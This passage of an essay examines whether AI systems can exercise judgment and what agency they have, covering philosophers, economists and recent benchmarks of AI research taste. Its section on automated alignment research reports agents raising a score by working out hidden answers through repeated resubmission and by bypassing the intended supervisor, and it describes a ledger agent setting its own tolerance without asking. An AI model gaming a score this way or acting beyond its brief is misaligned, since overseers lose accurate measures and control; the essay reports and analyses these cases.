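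An obvious reply to Weizenbaum is that people often judge well about lives they have not led. A celibate priest may give sensible advice about a marriage because he has listened to many couples. Language models have likewise learned from an enormous number of written accounts of illness, childhood and home. Weizenbaum could answer that the priest understands what couples tell him only because he shares nearly everything else with them, including having a body, having had parents and facing death. That may be right, but it doesn't settle how much written accounts can make up for a lack of experience, which is partly a question for experiment.

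Weizenbaum allowed that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and that some of these might be correct. He held that computers still ought not to be given such tasks, because they would decide on a basis that no human being should accept. This part of his case concerns who is entitled to judge, so improving the machines would not answer it.

### Reckoning and the world

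In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, called what computers do "reckoning" and contrasted it with judgment. He defined judgment as "a form of dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and said it has to suit the situation. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and friend of his, quotes this definition in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* (2026).

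Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence* illustrates the argument with a cup of coffee. If the cup on someone's desk seemed to leap two inches into the air, she would suspect that she had blinked, that somebody had knocked the desk, or that there had been an earthquake. Because impossible things don't happen, she would assume there was a mistake and look for it. She can do this because she holds what she seems to see accountable to the world. On this view, a reckoning system only manipulates the representations it receives, so it has nothing to hold them accountable to.

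Someone with judgment also holds her concepts accountable to the world, so she notices when the categories she was given no longer fit the situation. A child left in charge of a smaller one may say after a catastrophe, "But I did everything you said!" The excuse fails because no list of instructions can contain everything that might matter. Smith thought that, besides cleverness, judgment requires a system to care whether it has got things right and to be vulnerable to real threats.

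Smith was writing before the boom in large language models. He had in mind older AI that reasoned logically with symbols, and the deep-learning systems that followed, which combine huge numbers of weak correlations. Mitchell thinks his argument applies to language models too, because people hand them the world "on a silver platter". The text they learn from already divides the world into ledgers, payments and thefts, and Smith thought the real achievement was making that division. The University of Toronto Faculty of Information's *Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher at heart* (2026) reports that Güven Güzeldere, a researcher on AI and consciousness, similarly said that language models confirm Smith's critique rather than overcome it.

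But unlike the systems of 2019, AI agents act and then receive the results. Suppose the ledger agent's first script had paired every entry in two ledgers that have never agreed. As with the levitating cup, a sensible person would doubt the result, and would suspect that the script had compared a file with itself. An agent that checked the file names before reporting success would at least be behaving as Smith described.

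An agent can use the text it gets back to correct itself, just as a person uses signals from her eyes and ears, and this matters more than the form the feedback takes. So this part of Smith's argument no longer gives a reason in principle why machines must lack judgment. How reliably agents catch such mistakes is a practical question.

Mitchell's own version of the worry is also practical. She recalls a children's book in which Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. At the end he opens a door labelled "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors. However much an AI system trains on, she says, some things will remain outside its training data, and AI can't yet deal with them reliably. Tests can provide evidence for or against that claim, and better systems could make it false.

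The requirement to care is different, because an agent could check the file names every night without caring whether the books were right. Stakes came up earlier as a condition of having ends, but the issue for judgment is narrower. Smith meant that a judge must care whether she has got it right, not that she should have an interest in the outcome, since having money on the result makes an arbitrator worse.

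Caring of this kind makes people keep checking when nobody is watching and admit their mistakes. Perhaps training can instil dispositions that produce the same behaviour without any caring. If so, Smith's requirement is about what deserves the name "judgment", and it gives an employer no reason to expect worse results from systems that don't care. If only caring can produce this behaviour, the mistakes of systems that don't care should eventually reveal its absence, which makes the requirement partly testable.

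Smith also set a very high standard for judgment. He called it something to which human thinking should aspire, and many decisions that tired people make fall short of it. Deciding who should do a particular piece of work requires comparing what the machine usually does with what the available people usually do.

### Probabilities and payoffs

Economists have a more modest notion of judgment. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, begin with a standard model of choice under uncertainty. Someone has to choose an action without knowing which state the world is in. A prediction supplies the probability of each state. She also needs to know the payoff, which is how good or bad each action would be in each state. The expected value of an action is then

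E(action) = Σ P(state) × payoff(action, state)

where the sum runs over all the possible states. Economists normally take the payoffs as given. Agrawal and colleagues instead treat working them out as a costly activity in its own right, and call that activity judgment.

Their example is a bank that has to approve or refuse a card transaction. Suppose the software predicts a 0.9 probability that the transaction is legitimate. Approving a legitimate transaction gains the bank 10, and refusing gains nothing. If approving a fraud costs 50, the expected value of approving is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 9 − 5 = 4, so the bank should approve. If a fraud costs 100, the expected value is 9 − 10 = −1, so the bank should refuse. The same prediction leads to opposite decisions depending on the cost of a fraud, which the bank couldn't learn from a more precise prediction.

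The payoffs also determine how sure the bank has to be. If G is the gain from a legitimate transaction and L the loss from a fraud, approving is worthwhile when the probability of legitimacy is at least L/(G + L). With a gain of 10, that threshold is about 83% when a fraud costs 50 and about 91% when it costs 100. The accountant's five-cent tolerance similarly depends on how likely a small difference is to be innocent, and on how much worse it is to miss a theft than to waste an afternoon on rounding errors.

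Better prediction changes which judgments are useful. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Agrawal and colleagues distinguish between spotting hidden opportunities and spotting hidden costs. Suppose the accountant's firm is considering a new client who is equally likely to be good or bad. A good client brings in 10 and a bad one loses 12, so the average is −1 and the firm declines. If a partner notices a chance to earn an extra 15 from a good client, the average rises to 6.5 and the firm accepts. Noticing a hidden cost wouldn't change the decision, because the firm would decline anyway.

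Now suppose software can predict with certainty that the client is good. The firm accepts without the partner's help, so spotting the opportunity no longer affects the decision. But if she spots a hidden cost of 15, the payoff falls from 10 to −5 and the firm should decline. In this model, better prediction makes finding reasons to accept less valuable and finding reasons to decline more valuable. That fits the former Recurse Center participant's remark about valuing programmers who can say no.

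The economists assumed, rather than proved, that machines lack judgment. Agrawal and colleagues state that only humans can exercise judgment in their model, and justify this by saying that AI systems at the time had no way to work out a utility function that resides with humans. The model also leaves out much of what Kant meant by judgment, because it starts with a list of possible states that someone had to draw up. If a teenager buys shoes with a parent's card after a vague "all right, but nothing silly", the transaction is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly fraudulent, and the bank needs a better concept for such cases before it can assign them a payoff.

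### Learning the payoffs from choices

A system could learn something about payoffs by watching what people choose. Suppose a clerk at the bank approves transactions that are 90% likely to be legitimate and refuses those that are 80% likely, and the bank gains 10 from each legitimate one. She acts as if a fraud costs between 40 and 90, since approving would break even at a loss of 90 in the first case (9 − 0.1 × 90 = 0) and 40 in the second (8 − 0.2 × 40 = 0). Her choices at other probabilities would narrow the range.

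Agrawal and colleagues expected that prediction could come to replace judgment. When a person steps in because she sees a hidden cost, her intervention becomes data, and after enough interventions a machine may infer when such costs arise. They name several obstacles. Workers who are training their own replacement have a reason to sabotage the training. Some events, such as presidential elections, are too rare to learn from, and some people won't share the relevant information.

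Inferring payoffs from choices is also difficult because an observer who doesn't know what someone believed can mistake a difference in belief for a difference in values. The clerk may have recognised the shop and thought the 90% transaction was 95% safe. In that case, her approval shows only that she puts the cost of a fraud at no more than 190.

Her choices may also be wrong. If she approves too many transactions on Friday afternoons, a system that only predicts her choices will do the same. A good apprentice would learn from her but recognise the Friday approvals as lapses. To do that, he needs some standard for telling her mistakes from her values. He could get part of it from her other behaviour, such as regretting an approval on Monday, and so could a system with a fuller record. The rest would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from what other people consider careless.

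Developers of language models already use people's choices in this way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training shifts the model towards the kinds they prefer. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) treats this as literally building preferences into a system. He asks whether developers should do that or instead train a system to give accurate probabilities and let users apply their own preferences afterwards.

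He argues for keeping the two apart because training on preferences can change what the system learns. For example, a bank might have two groups of transactions, one 85% likely to be legitimate and the other 95%. If a fraud costs 50, the bank should approve both, so training a system with that cost built in does little to make it distinguish between them. It may give both groups a score of about 90%. If the cost of a fraud then rises to 100, approving the safer group would still gain an average of 4.5 per transaction, while approving the other would lose 6.5. But the bank can't tell the groups apart from their scores. Approving both would lose an average of 1 per transaction, so the bank refuses them all, including the profitable ones.

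Gans proves that, under certain conditions, keeping preferences out of training is at least as good as building them in for every decision problem of this kind. He shows that some common ways of weighting errors can violate those conditions. The result also assumes that users can work out the right decision from the probabilities. Where they find that hard, building the preferences in may serve them better. So a system can learn payoffs, within limits, but that alone doesn't settle whether its developers should have it apply them. The accountant might prefer an agent that reported every difference, with its likely cause, and let her set the tolerance.

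### Moral judgment and written codes

In a 2015 paper about weapons that would choose their own targets, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that machines cannot exercise moral judgment. According to John Danaher's commentary, *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), their first argument is that a machine could exercise moral judgment only if someone codified that judgment as an exhaustive list of principles, which nobody can do.

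Purves and colleagues mainly defend the claim that nobody can codify moral judgment. They rely partly on John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that any moral code, however subtle, would sometimes strike us as wrong if we applied it mechanically. Jonathan Dancy goes further and holds that moral judgment does not depend on general principles. A rule against lying, for instance, needs exceptions for planning a surprise party and for hiding a victim's whereabouts from a murderer, and nobody has produced a complete list of such exceptions.

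The premise about machines is the weak one. Danaher objects that machine learning lets a system infer its own principles from large sets of sample cases, so nobody has to write them down. A trained network still runs on an algorithm, which is a code, but the steps in that algorithm multiply and add numbers. They are not moral principles that someone could read and apply. McDowell argued that no list of statable principles captures what a good person sees. That could be true even if a calculation that nobody can put into words gives the right answer. Agrawal and colleagues give the more ordinary example of recognising a face, which people can do but struggle to explain, and which machine learning does without the explanation.

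Some people who build or study AI accept the point about codes but draw the opposite conclusion. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that machines that are both generally intelligent and good would have to make their own moral judgments. Anthropic's constitution for Claude puts a similar idea into practice. Anthropic grants that rules are more predictable and make a model harder to manipulate. But rules can't anticipate every situation, so it generally prefers to cultivate good values and judgment, much as employers trust experienced professionals to work without a checklist. It keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping anyone build weapons that could cause mass casualties.

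Anthropic also worries that a model could learn the wrong lesson from a rule that fits some situations badly. If Claude were trained to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this didn't help the person, it might learn more generally to put protecting itself ahead of helping people. Anthropic is therefore relying on the model's judgment, and whether it is right to do so depends on how the models perform.

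Purves and colleagues' second argument, which doesn't depend on codes, is that a moral agent must act for the right reasons. They imagine a racist who wants to kill people of a certain ethnicity and joins the army when his country fights a just war against them. He kills only legitimate targets and obeys every rule, yet something is badly wrong with his conduct and with a policy of sending such men to fight. They argue that a machine cannot act for moral reasons at all, so it resembles a soldier who is unmoved by moral considerations.

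This depends partly on whether a machine can act for reasons of any kind, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think some AI agents can. Even if it can't, it may make fewer mistakes than a person. Danaher compares a human soldier who understands what is at stake but picks a wrong target 20% of the time with a machine that has no moral reasons and picks a wrong one 5% of the time. Over 1,000 decisions, the soldier would pick 200 wrong targets and the machine 50. It would be hard to justify the additional 150 to the people targeted by saying that the soldier had better reasons. Purves and colleagues think a machine's lack of moral reasons always counts against using it, but they accept that other considerations can outweigh this objection.

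### Judging well and having the standing to judge

Even if the ledger agent were better than the accountant at telling which discrepancies matter, that would not entitle it to write them off. A retired judge watching a trial may see the right verdict before the presiding judge does, but she can't convict anyone. The presiding judge's verdict stands, even if she judged poorly, until a higher court overturns it. Skill is a reason to appoint a judge, but her authority comes from the appointment itself and from rules about appeal and removal.

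Kant and the economists are concerned with what it takes to judge well. Weizenbaum's refusal to let computers decide court cases, even correctly, is about standing, meaning who is entitled to judge. The best case for it is probably that a defendant is owed a decision from someone who can understand what prison would mean to her, though a defendant with a biased judge might disagree. People already accept software's decisions in smaller matters. Few cardholders object in principle when a program refuses a payment, if they can phone someone who can reverse it. The bank has given the program limited standing and left appeals to people.

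Anthropic's constitution also separates skill from standing. Anthropic relies on Claude's judgment in most of Claude's work, but does not want the model to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI systems, even when it is confident that it is right. Claude may object or decline to take part, but it should not deceive people or sabotage their work to get its way. Anthropic's reason is that people cannot yet verify whether a model's judgment deserves that much trust. On this reasoning, a long record of sound decisions and better ways of checking how the model reached them would count in favour of giving it more authority, whereas Weizenbaum thought that no record could justify making a computer a judge.

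## How well AI systems judge what is worth doing and what has succeeded

An employer can ask how often an agent's choices turn out well without settling what judgment requires in principle. Most measurements of this come from AI research, partly because AI companies want to automate that work. Agents in that field now do very well when someone has already defined success, but much less well when they have to recognise it themselves.

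### Choosing what to pursue

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models, given two research proposals, would pick the one that experienced researchers prefer. The proposals were about AI safety, the study of how to understand and reduce risks from AI systems. Claude Opus 4.6 read 93 proposals that people had written for a research fellowship and inferred questions that might have prompted them. After filtering and a few additions by hand, there were 45 questions, and Opus 4.6 wrote three new proposals for each.

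Ten safety researchers, four assigned to each question, scored these proposals from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

The discussions were necessary because the researchers' first scores hardly agreed. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a second researcher shared that preference 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions to find out why. In 17% of the disagreements, someone had misread the proposal, and in 9%, someone didn't know about relevant earlier work, which are problems a conversation can fix. But 23% came from different expectations about what would happen, such as how widely a technique would work, and 21% from weighing importance, feasibility and novelty differently.

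Discussion alone didn't improve agreement, which was 49% across all judgments afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only for judgments that researchers were strongly confident in after the discussion, and requiring a gap of at least two points between the scores raised it by about another 15 percentage points. Baig and colleagues kept the pairs that passed both filters and allowed no proposal to appear more than ten times, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

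For each pair, one confident researcher's preference counts as the right answer. To estimate how well another expert would do, Baig and colleagues randomly picked one score for each proposal from the two researchers who had not discussed it with the first. The proposal with the higher score was the one the first researcher preferred 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs that another researcher had scored in full, agreement was 83%.

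The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, got 60%, and the weakest got about 41%. A coin would average 50%, but its score on 92 pairs would vary, with a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 0.052

or 5.2 percentage points. Fable 5 was therefore about 1.9 standard deviations above chance. A single coin would do that well about 3% of the time, but if 19 people each tossed a coin for every pair, the chance that at least one of them would do that well is about 40%. The real uncertainty is larger still, because many of the pairs share a proposal.

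Fable 5 shows other signs of some ability at this. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it did more reasoning, and it got 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Together with its overall score, that implies it got only about four of the 18 other pairs right, in which both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues think models favour whichever proposal answers the question more directly, even though they are instructed not to. Models did 17 points better on those 18 pairs when the question was hidden from them. The explanation is plausible, but 18 pairs is a very small sample.

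Whether agreement with experts shows good judgment is also debatable. Nobody carried out the proposals in TASTE, so its right answers are experts' expectations. A model with better judgment than the experts would lose points whenever it disagreed with them. Earlier work by Si and colleagues, described in *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), gives some reason to doubt experts' expectations. Expert reviewers rated research ideas from language models as more novel than human ideas, but the models' advantage disappeared once researchers carried the ideas out.

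Still, TASTE measures whether a model could stand in for an employer's staff when they choose between projects, which the employer would want to know. A low score is also more informative than a high one would be, because TASTE contains only pairs on which an expert was confident and saw a large gap. A model that fails on these pairs probably lacks something the experts have, unless the experts share a mistake, whereas one that matched the experts might still do badly on close calls.

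*IdeaTaste* (2026) instead compares models' proposals with what researchers went on to do. Using the literature as it stood in 2025, six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the study compared with papers from 2026. The models took up the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely arrived at the concrete approaches that the researchers pursued. When experts reviewed proposals and papers without knowing which were which, the proposals that matched no human paper did worst, which suggests that they were not good ideas that researchers had missed.

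Kanke also had the experiments carried out. Six models each read recent papers on language technology, proposed five small experiments per paper and ranked them. A separate agent then attempted all 415 experiments, and three models judged which had been most valuable. The proposing model's first choice was the most valuable experiment in 38% of the sets of five, compared with 20% for a random pick. But taking the experiment the model had written down first worked about as well, so there is no evidence that ranking the experiments improved the choice.

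The agents tended to write down the obvious experiments first, and the models that judged the results also preferred obvious ones. The study had no human judges, who might have valued different experiments. For now, companies seem to have people decide what is worth doing. Kanke cites a May 2026 METR report that found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

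### Choosing the next step

Most decisions in research are smaller than the choice of a project. An engineer whose training run keeps crashing has to decide whether to read the logs, try again with half the data or ask a colleague. In its researchers' Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026, Anthropic found 129 moments when someone made a wrong choice before the work recovered. It showed several Claude models the work up to each of these moments and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the person did.

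Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the person's choice 51% of the time. In April 2026, Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time.

The test used only moments when Anthropic's researchers had chosen badly, so the 64% doesn't mean that Mythos Preview usually chooses better than they do. Anthropic says the comparison is not like-for-like and offers the figures mainly as a way to compare models over time.

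Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the person's next move had been a strong one. There, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If that figure holds for Mythos Preview, and if a share p of all decisions are wrong turns while the rest are strong moves, its suggestions would win more than half the time overall only if

0.64p + 0.20(1 − p) > 0.5

which requires p to be above about 0.68. In other words, the researchers would have to be going wrong at more than two thirds of their decisions. This is a rough calculation, since many real decisions are neither wrong turns nor strong moves.

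Anthropic ran the second test to check whether the judge was biased towards the models. The result rules out a judge that always sides with them, but not an effect of hindsight. In the first test, the judge compared a person's step that was known to have failed with an untested suggestion from the model. In the second, the person's step was known to have succeeded. This may explain some of the difference between 64% and 20%. The rise from 51% to 64% is more trustworthy because the same judge assessed both models' suggestions for the same moments, though a newer model may also be better at making a suggestion sound sensible.

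A researcher who wanted second opinions from the model wouldn't know at the time which of her decisions were wrong turns. She would have to ask for a suggestion at every step, and she would need good judgment about which suggestions to take in order to benefit.

### Working inside a chosen problem

Agents can beat people by a wide margin when people have fixed both the problem and the measure of success, as they had in Anthropic's project on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The share of the gap closed in that project was

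(S − W) / (C − W)

where W is the weak supervisor's accuracy, C is the strong model's accuracy when it trains on correct answers, and S is its accuracy when it has only the weak supervisor to learn from. If W were 60% and C were 80%, the two researchers' 23% would correspond to an accuracy of 64.6%, and the agents' 97% to 79.4%.

Those scores make the comparison look more even than it was. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that the two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, while the nine agents could invent methods and shared their findings as they went. The result shows that agents can improve a great deal on well-tuned existing methods, but not that they would beat two people who were also trying to invent new methods.

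Besides the problem and the score, people gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction to start from, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without these directions the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still closed almost three times as much of the gap as the researchers had. The agents also did worse when people gave them a fixed workflow than when people left them to work on their own.

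The agents had developed their methods on chat conversations. The best method also worked on mathematics, closing 94% of the gap, and on programming, closing 47%. The second-best improved results on mathematics but worsened them on programming. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the successful methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, where it gained half a point, too little to distinguish from noise.

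Some agents raised the score without solving the problem. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually correct, so it ignored the supervisor and had the strong model pick that answer. Agents also worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction, resubmitting the full set and checking whether the score went up. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks. The agents were very good at raising the score, but people had to notice when it no longer measured what they cared about.

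Anthropic suggests that a large volume of ideas might make up for a lack of research taste. If experiments are easy to run, agents can try a thousand and keep whichever works. But they need a reliable way to tell which one worked. An agent could easily write all 243 versions of the accountant's reconciliation script without knowing which one she wanted. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner later applied the approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour in models, such as deception and flattery. They too worked with failures that public tests can already measure.

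Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, made a fairer comparison between models and people. They set eight problems in AI development and recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem. Models and experts only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. The same coding agent did all the programming, so programming skill could not decide the outcome. The study measured how much computing time each model or expert needed to reach a given score.

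The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each problem (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that rate, it would take about 17 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 40 hours. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a genuinely new component, and neither did the experts' submissions.

The models also had a fast and accurate score to guide them, which real research rarely provides. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times that of the experts to 0.54 times. With only four problems, the drop was not statistically significant. The experts were not tested without the scoring method, so it is unknown whether their efficiency would have fallen as much.

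In the strongest human runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the expert first measured how much the results varied when nothing had changed, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. It reached good scores efficiently, but was worse than the experts at telling whether a result was real.

### Judging finished work

No automatic score can settle whether a research paper is good. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results as they would a conference submission. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data differ from the data a model is suited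 to. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credits for running experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments, with almost no technical help. This surprised the people who had helped plan the study. Of the eleven who answered a question about whether the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, nine had expected them to.

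Neither paper was good enough. On a scale from 1 to 6, the graders gave one a 2 and the other a 1.

The agents' initial ideas were reasonable, and the graders said these ideas resembled their own first approaches. But the agents dropped their ideas too soon, after testing them on small or artificial datasets. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a handful of signals from inside a model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the inference "a huge leap".

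The agents could have known this, because each could send its draft to a separate copy of the model that was given only the paper and a referee's form. In about fifteen rounds, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders raised later. It also pointed out that a negative result on six hand-designed statistics didn't show that nothing would work. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unused.

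So the model could identify the flaws, but the agents didn't act on them sensibly. This was partly because the reviewer listed the fatal flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as equally important.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's harness, and saw nearly all the same failures. Newer models might do better, and the team plans to test some.

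### Models as graders

Both papers in that study deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected every paper would have matched the excellent record of the study's reviewer, as Kirgis and colleagues point out. One of the outside AI reviewing tools that the agents consulted did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its recommendation too much weight.

Other studies have found graders that are too lenient. Kanke cites work by Ho and colleagues in which language models leaned strongly towards approval when judging the soundness of research proposals. Kanke also cites two studies in which agents were overconfident about their success on coding tasks. A grader's verdict can also depend on irrelevant details. In TASTE, swapping the order of two proposals changed the probabilities that models gave by up to 25 percentage points. The reviewer in the study by Kirgis and colleagues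 may have been strict because its instructions told it to act as a qualified referee, in which case its verdicts partly reflect those instructions and not only the papers.

Kanke tested whether an agent, which knows why it made each choice, judges its own work better than an outsider does. Before any of the experiments ran, each agent stated how likely each one was to meet a target the agent had set. A fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the original paper and the plans, forecast the same outcomes. Kanke compared the forecasts using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the target was met, 0 if it wasn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

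The agents scored 0.192, and the fresh copies did about as well. Both beat the 0.240 scored by a forecaster who knew only how often such targets were met for the other papers. So the models could predict results to some extent, but the agents gained no measurable advantage from having read further and designed the experiments themselves. Four of the six models gave probabilities that were too high, and two gave ones that were too low.

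Kanke also found that agents' rankings agreed more with those of models from the same company than with those of models from other companies. Models from the same company may therefore miss the same errors, so one model's approval of another's work adds less evidence than it seems to. Much of the evidence about AI judgment relies on one model grading another. A Claude model judged the 129 research moments, and models supplied every label in Kanke's own study.

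### Whether research taste can be learned

Anthropic suggests that research taste may be just another ability that AI systems lack for a while and then acquire, as they did with explaining why a joke is funny. The rise from 51% to 64% on the research moments fits this view. So does Jaffe and Sherburn's finding that the efficiency of the best models relative to experts has doubled about every three months since December 2025. But the quality of the models' final results has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of speeding up, and the test didn't cover choosing a problem.

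The contrary view is that taste requires feedback that training doesn't provide. When a model is learning to program, its code can be tested within seconds, millions of times over. A researcher may wait years to find out whether she picked a good problem. By then, hundreds of other decisions have affected the result, and she never learns what would have come of the problems she turned down. Models also get little practice at choosing, because somebody else has chosen most of the tasks they train on. Anthropic grants that the judgment that makes a great researcher might not come from more computing power and data.

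But people also learn taste from slow and noisy feedback, so such feedback can't make taste impossible to learn. A researcher may complete only a few dozen projects in her career, and she learns a good deal from colleagues' reactions and from watching other people's projects fail. Models could even have better feedback than people in one respect. Kanke's study ran every experiment, including those the agents had ranked last, for roughly $15 to $24 per set of five. A model trained on such records would learn what happened to ideas it would have rejected. However, an experiment lasting less than an hour can show whether an effect exists, but not whether it was worth looking for.

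The two views are closer than they appear, because the second allows that models could acquire taste. If a model trained on the outcomes of many finished projects then chose problems well, that would confirm that models had lacked feedback, and the limitation would be gone. The strongest evidence for the first view would be models that got better at choosing problems without such training, simply because they had become more capable in general. If models instead kept getting better for several generations at solving problems they were given, but hardly improved at choosing problems, that would support the second view.

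The evidence so far slightly favours the second view. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the strongest models available for long, practical tasks, but both scored close to chance on TASTE. However, Fable 5 improved with more reasoning, which suggests that general ability can help. A single year of models is too little evidence for a firm conclusion.

Training a model on experts' preferences until it scored 77% on TASTE would not show that it has taste, because it might have learned only what experts like. In a better test, a model and a group of experts would each choose 20 of 100 proposals, and all 100 would then be carried out. Some years later, reviewers who didn't know who had chosen what would decide which projects had been worthwhile. If 30 projects were worthwhile, someone choosing at random would pick about six of them, with a standard deviation of just under two, so a model that picked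 ten or more would probably have some taste. This test would be slow and very expensive. Kanke proposes a smaller version, in which agents and human researchers each receive the same fixed budget to divide among experiments. It would give results much sooner, but only on questions that small experiments can settle.

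## What kind of agency can be attributed to an AI system

The ledger agent already does more than a formula in a spreadsheet, whatever later tests show about research taste. It pursues a goal by trying something, looking at the result and trying something else, which is agency of some kind. But people who ask "Is it really an agent?" usually want to know something more specific. An engineer may want to know whether it can finish a job unattended, and a lawyer whether it can take the blame if the job goes wrong. The answer can easily be yes to the first question and no to the second.

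### Seven capacities

In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), the computer scientist Chai and the philosopher Railton describe agency through seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees, rather than through a single definition. The table applies these capacities to an ordinary thermostat, the ledger agent and the accountant. The entries are rough because Chai and Railton don't grade these three themselves.

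| Capacity | Thermostat | Ledger agent | Accountant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation: detecting its surroundings, its own state and its options | The temperature only | Whatever reaches the prompt | Ledgers, colleagues, her own tiredness |
| Goal-directedness: having or acquiring goals and spending resources on them | Keeps to a temperature someone set | Pursues its brief and forms sub-goals | Forms, ranks and drops goals |
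| Expectation: estimating the value of each option | None | Some, within the task | Yes, including what a mistake would cost her firm |
| Decision-making: selecting and starting an action | One fixed rule | Wide choice of method | Also decides whether to do the task at all |
| Planning and self-monitoring: carrying out sequences of actions over time | None | Long sequences, but unreliable checks on the result | Plans over years |
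| Learning: revising expectations when they prove wrong | None | Within a session, then only through saved notes | Lasting |
| Autonomy: exercising the other six without outside control | Runs unattended, but has little to exercise | Runs unattended within its permissions | Works within her job, and can leave it |

Seven capacities with only three grades each would give 3⁷ = 2,187 possible profiles, but the question "Is it an agent?" allows only two answers. The profiles also can't all be ranked on a single scale. A chess program may plan far better than a robot vacuum cleaner but, unlike the vacuum, have no way of detecting a chair.

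Chai and Railton call some very simple things agents. Although a sponge larva has only the precursor of a nervous system, it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor. A grain of sand might drift along the same path, but only the larva's movements are best explained as using what it detects to get something done. A motion-sensitive light switch also responds to its surroundings, but its responses are fixed, and Chai and Railton see little agency in it.

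Chai and Railton observe that people mostly supply the goals of today's AI agents, while the systems form sub-goals and plans. A passenger tells a driverless car where to go, and the car determines when to change lanes. This is close to the common account of who decides what, but Chai and Railton treat it as a fact about current systems rather than about agents in general, since animals and people revise their goals as well as their plans. Fixed responses take few resources and work well while conditions stay the same, but an agent that can change its goals copes better when conditions change.

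One of their examples is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and became stronger as its developers removed human input. This suggests that developers may have reasons to loosen control. But the example is only about means, since the developers removed human advice on how to play and kept the human decision that the program should try to win.

### Three measures for regulators

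Most of these capacities also make a system more intelligent. Boddy and Joseph want to measure agency separately from intelligence, because a regulator might accept a very capable system in a power station as long as it did little on its own initiative. They object that existing tests of AI agents mix the two, for instance by counting completed tasks. They propose to measure preference rigidity, goal persistence, and independent operation, which is how far a system proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of asking a person.

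Each measure would have its own slider, from −1 to 1, for adjusting the model's internal activity. An agent in critical infrastructure might be set to low rigidity, low independence and high persistence, so that it kept working on its task but still deferred to people. A research assistant could have more independence. Regulators could set limits for each industry, and insurers could charge more for agents with higher readings.

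The measures are not as separate from intelligence as Boddy and Joseph hope. A system needs some intelligence to make reasonable assumptions and to find a new strategy when the old one fails, which is part of what they mean by persistence. A thermostat lacks this ability, yet it would outscore the accountant on rigidity and arguably on independence, because it never changes its preference and never asks for clarification. The measures make sense only for systems that already have a fair number of the seven capacities, such as the agents Boddy and Joseph have in mind. For those systems, they indicate how much the system does on its own account, which can be too much. The ledger agent, for example, showed independence when it set the five-cent tolerance, but it would have done better to ask.

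### Predicting a system by its goals

Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is a way of predicting what a system will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires and working out what it would be sensible for it to do. If this works, Dennett counts it as an intentional system, "whatever its innards" (quoted in Popa, 2021, *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*).

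Predicting behavior from a goal works quite well for the ledger agent. Someone who knows only that the agent is trying to explain the unmatched entries can predict that it will convert a file that arrives in a new format, look for a copy of a missing file, and stop once every entry is explained. If ten such yes-or-no predictions were no better than coin tosses, all ten would come true on average once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts.

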